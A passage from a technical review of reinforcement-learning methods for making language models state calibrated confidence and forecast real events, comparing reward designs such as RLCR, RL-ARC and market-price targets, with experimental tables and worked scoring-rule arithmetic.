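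The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. On three sets of maths problems, RLCR was about as accurate as correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and had a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). The classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

RLCR's written analyses of the maths problems were generic and rarely referred to particular steps. To improve them, the researchers took 500 of the base model's solutions, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each without a confidence number, and finetuned Qwen on the results before starting reinforcement learning. This warm-up raised the AUROC on maths to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

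Most of this accuracy loss, which at first looked like forgetting caused by the finetuning, came from a habit the model picked up in maths training. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there restored accuracy to 49.8% but also raised ECE to 0.21.

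### Using confidence to weight votes

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several responses and take the most frequent answer. If the model also states its confidence in each response, that confidence can weight the vote. For example, if three responses give answer X at 20% confidence and two give Y at 70%, X wins an ordinary vote but Y wins the weighted one by 1.4 to 0.6. On average across HotpotQA and the six other tasks, weighted voting was more accurate than either ordinary voting or picking the single most confident response.

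Repeated sampling also exposes contradictions between a model's confidences. If only one answer can be right, the confidences the model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. With RLCR, these sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks.

### Does reasoning about uncertainty cause the gain?

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each trained model with and without the analysis.

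| Model and prompt | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | Tokens per response, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness-only, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness-only, without analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The reward matters far more than the analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR kept about four fifths of its advantage over training on correctness alone and used less than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained on correctness alone for an analysis helped only a little.

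This comparison may even overstate the value of the analysis, because the researchers removed it only at test time, from a model that had always written an analysis before stating its confidence. A model trained without the analysis might do better than 0.09.

They also trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether a response was correct. Some were trained on RLCR's responses with the confidence number deleted, and others on the correctness-only model's responses, which contain no analysis. The two smaller classifiers did better with RLCR's responses, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Since a large enough classifier could find signs of error in the solution itself, the analysis seems to make those signs easier to find rather than add new information.

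### How well RLCR works in other experiments

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B-Instruct with an RLCR-style reward on trivia questions, none of which changed the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised finetuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't rule out the method for this model.

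One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that appear in the model's own samples, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If nearly all of those values are above 90%, training has few lower values to reinforce.

The incentive may also have been too small. For a model that is right 76% of the time, lowering its confidence from 92% to 76% adds only 0.16², or about 0.03, to the average reward. At 92% confidence, a right answer gets 1.84 more reward than a wrong one, so differences in correctness could easily obscure the gain from lowering confidence. The incentive was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which started with 40% accuracy on HotpotQA and an average confidence of roughly 93%. Correcting that gap adds about 0.28 to the average reward.

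A model's stated confidences can remain coarse even after successful training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that written confidences, including RLCR's, concentrate on a few values, which the model gives to both right and wrong answers. It attributes this to sampling the number as text, which no change of reward can fix, and proposes a numerical readout that training can adjust directly.

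### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated RLCR's maths training on three models and found a larger cost in accuracy. Their own method, RL-ARC, asks the model for two numbers: its confidence q in the answer and its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. The reward is RLCR's with an extra penalty:

- for a right answer, a multiple of (q − r)²
- for a wrong answer, a multiple of r²

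The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model gives low confidence to the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
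| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness-only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Correctness-only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR improved calibration in every case, but on maths it left the Llama model seven points less accurate than correctness-only training did. Lee and Lee's tests include competition problems, which these models often get wrong. RLCR's weak incentive to improve on hard questions may partly explain the lower accuracy, though nobody has tested this.

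RL-ARC did better than RLCR on both measures throughout the table. But its full reward isn't a proper scoring rule for q. If both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = 0.4 and r = 0.2. A bias towards low confidence helps on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident, but could do harm on tasks where they aren't.

With only one of the penalties, the best q is p again, because the model can avoid the penalty by adjusting r. Lee and Lee tested each penalty alone with Qwen2.5-7B. On the other tasks, using only the penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than the full method, while using only the penalty for right answers gave 0.21, no better than RLCR. So the calibration gain seems to come from discouraging confidence in reasoning that fails. Either penalty alone recovered at least a point of accuracy.

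### Scoring only the confidence

Training only the stated confidence, and not the answer, avoids any trade-off with accuracy. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had Llama 3 8B answer a trivia question, then fixed that answer and trained only the tokens that state a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, with the probability kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the reward stays finite. It needs no separate term for rewarding correct answers because the model can't raise the reward by changing its answer.

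On TriviaQA, training reduced ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's internal activity had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82). The trained model also did better than the probe on new subjects, with an ECE of 0.11 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.21 for the probe and 0.45 for the untrained model. On common-sense questions, training raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64 but did not improve ECE, which was 0.29 after training.

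Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach on HotpotQA. They started from their correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy. They suggest that correctness-only training may have left the model with too little variety in its outputs, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The good results on TriviaQA show that training the two skills together isn't always necessary.

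### Scoring each sentence

In LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues train a model to state its confidence after every sentence it writes, and they reward each confidence with the log score. This training can change the sentences as well as the confidences, so they also had their models rate fixed biographies. On these, Llama 3 8B's ECE was 0.258 after supervised finetuning and 0.042 after GRPO. It was 0.073 after direct preference optimisation, which used the fact-checker's scores as the preferred ratings and random scores as the rejected ones.

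Reinforcement learning may have done better because supervised finetuning treats every number except the target as equally wrong, whereas a scoring rule penalizes a 9 less than a 0 when the sentence is true. The models' rating probabilities for one true sentence, about a Cambridge college, are consistent with this. The GRPO model's most likely ratings were 10, 9, 8 and 7, in that order, while the finetuned model's were 10, 0, 1 and 4. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the absolute and squared differences between confidence and factuality, but the log reward gave the best calibration.

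LoVeC also processed 792 requests about 20 times faster than a leading method that compares repeated samples. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation between confidence and factuality by about five points, so repeated samples contain information that the model's ratings don't capture.

### Rewards built from abstention thresholds

RLCR's formula also follows from a different starting point. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance p of being right is at least t, and otherwise prefers "I don't know". In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns exactly when p is above t.

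Now let the model state a confidence q, and show its answer only to users whose threshold is no higher than q. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is

q(2c − 1) + (q − q²) = 2cq − q² = c − (q − c)².

The first term comes from users who see the answer and the second from those who don't. The total equals RLCR's reward, so the reward can be read as the average benefit to users with every possible tolerance for error. Other distributions of thresholds give other proper scoring rules, including one close to the log score.

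Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with this reward on maths problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model was right 39.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.16. With correctness-only training, it was right 36.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.52. Stating the same confidence for every answer would have scored 0.24 at best, so the model could often tell which of its answers here were right.

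They then tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so the model became better at ranking its answers. But it was right only 5.8% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.34, far worse than the 0.05 it would have scored by stating 6% confidence in every answer.

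PPO already trains a critic to predict the reward, and the critic's prediction can also serve as a confidence estimate. On BeyondAIME, this estimate had a Brier score of 0.14, better than that of the model's stated confidence, but on SimpleQA it did much worse (0.53 against 0.34 for the stated confidence).

Wu and colleagues also extended the method to individual steps of a solution, although the reward still depended only on the final answer. Multiplying the steps' confidences is misleading because ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, a sensible confidence for a wrong solution, even though every step is overconfident. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to single out the weakest step. This approach gave an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

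A more direct approach is to put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which usually cancels the larger penalty meant to come with a stricter threshold. The paper's solution is to remove the division and scale down the largest penalties gradually during training.

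With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% required at the strictest threshold. The researchers also trained RLCR models and applied the same thresholds to their stated confidences. On a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the threshold, RLCR did better at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), but the new method did better at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236).

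The new method can respond to a change of 0.01 in the threshold, whereas the RLCR model the paper examined stated only multiples of 0.1. But a stated confidence is more useful when readers of the same answer have different thresholds.

### Several answers with probabilities

A doctor may need several possible diagnoses, not just the most likely one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. With a single answer, this reward reduces to the one used in RLCR.

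They compared this with sampling a single-answer RLCR model three times.

| Task | Training | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Single-answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| | Three-answer | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, evidence missing | Single-answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
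| | Three-answer | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Programming | Single-answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| | Three-answer | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The three-answer model found more right answers with less than half as many tokens, because it didn't repeat its reasoning for each answer. On medical diagnosis, though, its top answer was right much less often. This dataset counts a diagnosis as right if it is on a list of plausible conditions, so a well-calibrated 40% means a 40% chance that the diagnosis is on the list, not a 40% chance that the patient has the condition.

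On HotpotQA, calibration got worse. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be right, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. A much lower total would earn a higher reward on average, but the tendency was strong, and training didn't explore enough alternatives to change it.

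## How are models trained on the outcomes of real events?

Most of the methods so far need known answers. For a forecast of a real event, the answer becomes known once the event happens or fails to happen, and a scoring rule can then grade the forecast.

### The set-up

Most researchers train models on events that have already happened, because waiting for events to resolve makes training slow. They choose events that came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from, so the model hasn't learned the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that waits instead. Each day it generates about 2,000 questions and stores the model's forecasts, then fills in the rewards when the events resolve.

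*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The predictor, which is being trained, receives a question and news published up to a certain date, and gives a probability. The resolver, a fixed model, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. It isn't shown the forecasts, so the predictor can't learn to influence its decisions. But the predictor would still learn from any consistent bias in those decisions. For example, if the resolver tended to mark unreported events as not having happened, the predictor would learn to give probabilities that are too low.

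The predictor must also have no access to the answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish answers that leak through material in the prompt from answers that leak through the model's original training text.

*Forecasting with RL*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a model-training service, gives a small worked example. One question is whether Real Madrid will beat Paris Saint-Germain. The prompt contains summaries of six articles available on 8 July 2025, the rule for settling the question and its closing time, but no betting price. The model replies with a probability and receives a reward of 1 minus its Brier penalty. Real Madrid didn't win, so a probability of 0.4 would receive a reward of 0.84.

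The guide trains Qwen3.8-27B on 1,024 questions from events that closed before 20 October 2025, and tests it on 256 questions from events that first appeared on or after that date. Over 128 training steps, the average test reward rose from 0.800 to 0.829. The rise was uneven, and the reward reached 0.826 after 64 steps before falling to 0.807 after 96. Always answering 50% would earn 0.750, and always giving the share of training questions that resolved yes would earn 0.771.

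### Why one outcome is a noisy lesson

Suppose the available news makes an event 70% likely, and the model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, as it will seven times out of ten, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, so training reinforces the 90% forecast even though 70% is correct given the news. In the other three cases, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, and training reinforces the 70% forecast.

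The wrong lesson is more common but also weaker. The 90% forecast wins by 0.08 and loses by 0.32, so over many such events the 70% forecast comes out ahead by an average of

0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

This equals (0.9 − 0.7)², as the algebra of the Brier score says it should.

It takes many questions to distinguish this average from luck. On a single question, the 70% forecast's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.18, more than four times its mean. It takes about 84 questions for the mean to be two standard errors above zero. Favouring 70% over 75% with the same reliability takes about 1,300 questions.

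Sampling more forecasts for the same question doesn't reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Researchers therefore need thousands of different questions, preferably about unrelated events.

### Forecasting from headlines

In the simplest design, the model controls only the probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as the market's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while it was open and collected news headlines from before that date. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model read the question and the headlines and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score and did not depend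 on the market price.

In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. They presented the questions in chronological order and used each one only once, because on a second pass the model being trained would start to learn what had happened instead of how likely it had been.

The test had 1,265 Polymarket questions, with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The trained models in the table used ReMax, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned baseline.

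| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The final model was more accurate and better calibrated than o1, which is probably many times larger. But it closed only about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

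Training sometimes made the model's forecasts too extreme. With standard GRPO, 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but possible. The Brier score does little to prevent this, since giving 0 to an event with a 1% chance worsens the expected score by only 0.0001.

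Removing GRPO's division by the spread of rewards cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, but the resulting model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-word. Turtel and colleagues then added guardrails, using a separate scorer to deduct reward for passages in other languages, gibberish and missing explanations. With the guardrails and the larger training set, 13% of forecasts were extreme, and garbled text became rarer but still occurred.

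They also simulated buying one contract on each test question, at the last market price plus one cent, on whichever side the model's forecast implied was too cheap. The final model made $52 on bets costing $433, a return of 12%, and o1 made $39.

A forecaster can profit by betting against a more accurate market, because it only has to be right about whether the price is too high or too low. Suppose an event is 60% likely, the market price implies 55%, and the model's forecast is 90%. The market's forecast is much better, but buying a contract for 56 cents that pays $1 if the event happens still earns four cents on average.

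Almost all the model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. On questions priced near 0% or 100%, the model's bets did no better than chance. Even the untrained model made a profit, which is a reason for caution about the simulation. The simulation assumed that bets could still be placed at the last quoted price, which may be out of date in a thinly traded market.

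### Making questions from the news

People write too few forecasting questions for large-scale training, and most of those questions are yes-or-no, so a model can often be right for bad reasons. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead generated questions with free-text answers, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model is much less likely to guess these answers by luck, so a right answer is better evidence of good reasoning.

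Their procedure was:

1. DeepSeek-V3 read 248,321 articles from five news outlets and wrote three questions about each, with short answers from the article.
2. Llama 4 Maverick rejected questions that didn't look ahead or that the article didn't clearly settle. This left 40% of the questions.
3. It picked the best remaining question from each article, which left 21%.
4. It rewrote any wording that gave away the answer, and a text search removed questions that still contained it.
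5. Filters on the type of answer and the date left 52,183 questions, or 7%.

The fourth step was essential because more than 40% of the questions chosen in step 3 contained the answer. Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 questions that passed all the filters gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

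The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, started from Qwen3-8B. It reads a question and up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the question resolved. It then writes one answer and the probability q that the answer is right. A second model checks whether the answer matches what happened. The score is the same as the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues.

Because RLCR gives little incentive to guess on hard questions, the model trained with that reward alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on about 40% of questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025, while "Unknown" gets zero. Chandak and colleagues therefore added another point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward of that guess to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability q, so stating the true probability is still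 best. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved with no loss in the Brier score.

The researchers tested OpenForecaster-8B on 302 free-text questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though somewhat less accurate than the other large models. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions and on two sets of exam-style questions unrelated to forecasting.

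Skill didn't transfer fully between question types. Training on 20,000 free-text questions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, but didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions did roughly the reverse. The final training set therefore included 2,000 Metaculus questions.

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's long-range forecasts were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Their main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but their detailed results show only 15% and 4%. On the check that compares an event with its opposite, the trained model was 46% worse by one measure and 37% worse by the other.

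Distillation can also come before reinforcement learning. In one variant, the researchers first finetuned Qwen3-8B on Grok 3 Mini's reasoning about 10,000 forecasting questions. The final model was more accurate and almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score was slightly worse, probably because its confidence was less sharp.

### Training one part of a larger system

The forecasting company Mantic beat most professional forecasters in a 2025 Metaculus tournament, using ordinary language models inside a larger system. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, describes what happened when the company then trained the model that makes the final prediction.

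Search agents research the question and summarise their findings. The prediction model reads the summary, describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, and gives each a weight. Suppose one scenario has a weight of 20% and gives the event an 80% chance of happening before the deadline, while another has a weight of 80% and gives it a 5% chance. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%.

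Mantic ran the research once for each of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and stored the results. It then trained only the prediction model, gpt-oss-120b, with a Brier reward. The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament and a log score rescaled so that a constant 50% forecast gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

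In Mantic's experiment, the research and the scenario tool together raised the score more than training alone did. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them.

The overlap in dates weakens the test somewhat. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned from events that took place after those in the test. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by splitting the questions chronologically.

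### Training the search for evidence

*AlphaBet* trains a single model, GLM-4.5-Air, both to find evidence and to make forecasts. The model can search a news archive that ends on the forecast date, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for each possible outcome. The training set has 3,965 forecasting tasks, which cover 1,028 Polymarket events at three to ten dates each. Each forecast gets a Brier score based on the eventual outcome. Using several dates lets the model practise on the same event with little evidence and with much more, but it doesn't average out luck as adding events would, because there are still only 1,028 outcomes.

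The paper splits a forecaster's avoidable error into two parts. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the best possible forecast from everything in the archive on that date, h the best possible forecast from what the model actually found, and p the forecast it gave. Compared with always forecasting q, the average extra Brier penalty is

E(q − h)² + E(h − p)².

The first term is the information gap, the loss from missing evidence. The second is the reporting gap, the loss from giving the wrong probability for the evidence found. The two add up because h is the average of q over all cases that look the same to the model.

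Suppose the articles that the model found justify a forecast of 60%. Half the time, an article it missed would raise this to 90%, and half the time it would lower it to 30%. The information gap is 0.3² = 0.09. If the model forecasts 80% instead of 60%, the reporting gap is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.13. Better searching can reduce the information gap, but better calibration can reduce only the reporting gap.

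The researchers tested the model on events from March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo has 230 events with several forecast dates each, and FutureX has 343 questions with one date each. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all the options, so they are much higher than the scores for yes-or-no questions above.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier, FutureX |
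|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

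Training at several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training at one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. A version that carried notes from one date to the next did slightly worse than one without notes. This may be because the reward for a good late forecast doesn't credit the earlier notes that helped with it.

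The comparison is a little unfair to OpenForecaster's method. The method produces one answer with one probability, so on Forecast-Dojo the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. The model was also trained on fixed passages, and when it had to search, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

To see which of the two gaps had shrunk, the researchers tested four readers that couldn't search. They gave the readers the trained agent's articles, the untrained agent's articles or no articles. The table shows the readers' Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo.

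| Reader | No articles | Untrained agent's articles | Trained agent's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after AlphaBet training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every reader did better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of the readers were models from other companies, so the agent evidently found articles that are more useful in general. But changing the reader mattered much more. Given the same articles, the trained GLM beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Replacing both the articles and the reader improved the score by 0.074, and better searching accounts for only about a fifth of that.

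The full agents improved more, from 0.731 to 0.626. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because an unusable forecast got the worst possible score in the main test but was scored in the reader test as if it gave every outcome equal probability.

With no articles, the untrained GLM scored 0.801, worse than giving every option the same probability. Training improved this to 0.765, so the model learned, in part, to be less confident when it had little information.

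### What the gains came from

These studies used different starting models and tests, so their scores don't show which method is best. Comparisons within each study are better evidence of what helped.

Combining several forecasts from one model adds little. The clearest comparison is in *Future-as-Label*, which tested Qwen3-32B on 293 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Taking the median of seven forecasts improved the score to 0.239, while training on 5,120 generated questions improved it to 0.179 with a single forecast. The median was also slightly worse calibrated than a single forecast from the untrained model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.229 against 0.218, whereas training lowered the ECE to 0.104. If a model is overconfident in every sample, the median will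 be overconfident too.

Much of that gain could come from correcting overconfidence. An ECE of 0.218 adds at least 0.218², or about 0.05, to the Brier score, and the total improvement from training was 0.068.

Combining different models is more promising because their errors differ. Mantic's best mix of five forecasts had two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing the trained model reduced performance more than removing any other model except Grok 4. However, Mantic seems to have chosen the mix using the test questions, so the mix's advantage could be smaller on new questions.

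More data helps, but it is hard to say how much. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the first 10,000 questions improved the Brier score by 0.016. Adding another 100,000 questions and combining seven forecasts improved it by a further 0.009. Chandak and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on subsets of different sizes, and its accuracy and Brier score kept improving as the subsets grew. Llama started out weaker than Qwen3, with no earlier reinforcement learning, so it had more room to improve.

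Evidence improved forecasts substantially wherever researchers measured its effect. Adding retrieved passages raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tested. In AlphaBet's reader test, the untrained agent's articles improved every reader's Brier score by at least 0.099, several times the further gain from training the agent. Training the search takes a lot of compute. AlphaBet's run took 62 hours on 136 GPUs, or about 8,400 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for OpenForecaster-8B, though much of the difference must come from the larger size of AlphaBet's model, GLM-4.5-Air.

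The choice between the Brier and log scores seems to matter less. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score, perhaps because its penalties have a limit. *Future-as-Label* got its large gain with the log score, with probabilities restricted to between 0.001 and 0.999. AlphaBet trained the same model with each score, and after 39 steps the Brier-trained version forecast slightly better by both measures, with a Brier score of 0.673 against 0.687 and a log score of −1.52 against −1.54.

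## Can market prices, past frequencies or other forecasters stand in for the outcome?

A single outcome says little about how likely an event was, and it may take months to arrive. Some researchers therefore score a model's forecasts against another estimate of the probability, such as a prediction-market price, which is available immediately. (The surrogate reader is a different kind of stand-in, since it imitates a reader and has no information about the event.)

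Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. The outcome will be 1 or 0, and its average squared distance from 0.7 is its variance:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If an event's true probability is 0.7 and its market price is 0.65, the price's squared error is only 0.05² = 0.0025. But the noise in outcomes averages out over many events. The average outcome of n independent events with this probability has a variance of 0.21/n, which falls to 0.0025 at n = 84 and keeps falling as n grows. If the market underprices all such events by 0.05, averaging more prices won't reduce that error.

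Xu and colleagues say that training on market prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias, which can come from thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that prices are better targets for rare kinds of event, such as presidential elections, and outcomes are better when there are many similar events to learn from.

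### Market prices as the reward

The simplest price-based reward is the negative squared distance between the forecast and the price. It is highest when the two match, so it gives the model little incentive to be more accurate than the market. Suppose the price is 65%, but the model finds evidence that the true chance is 80%. Raising its forecast to 80% would improve its expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, but lower the price-based reward by the same amount. The model might still do slightly better than the market by averaging out random errors in prices, but it would learn any systematic errors.

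There is some evidence that market prices can be improved on. Turtel and colleagues simulated bets on Polymarket using their outcome-trained model. When the market price was between 40% and 60%, the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Training the model to match prices would have discouraged the disagreements that made those bets profitable.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose using prices together with outcomes. One version adds a penalty to the outcome reward when the forecast differs from the price, and gives the penalty less weight for markets with few participants. If the reward and penalty both use squared distance with equal weight, this is equivalent to scoring the forecast against the midpoint between the outcome and the price. In the example above, the midpoint averages 0.675, so its bias is half the price's, and its variance is 0.0525, a quarter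 of the outcome's.

Some ways of combining market prices with outcomes still favour copying the market. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Danny Halawi and colleagues that counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the price, in the direction of the outcome. At a price of 60%, this accepts forecasts from 60% to 75% if the event happens and from 45% to 60% if it doesn't. If this were the reward, a model could always earn it by repeating the price.

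The price can also come from a later date than the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance in December, and a test in February is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 50%. An accurate February price would still average 70%, but its variance would be 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, an intermediate price like this was sometimes a better target than either the original price or the outcome. They suggest using a model's own later forecast where no market exists, but this would add the model's errors to the target.

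### A model trained only on prices

In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models with GRPO on Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions. Each prompt included a short news summary. The reward was a log score that used the market's probabilities in place of the outcome, so a forecast of q at a market price of m received m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q).

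During training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from −1.66 to −0.42. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions reached −0.31 and −0.41, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 with the same summaries. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models. But these scores measure agreement with Polymarket, so a model that copied every price would get the best possible score however the events turned out. The experiment shows that small models can learn to imitate a market better than Claude did, but not that they forecast events better.

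The trained models also depended heavily on those summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire question had already resolved yes, and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was under 1%.

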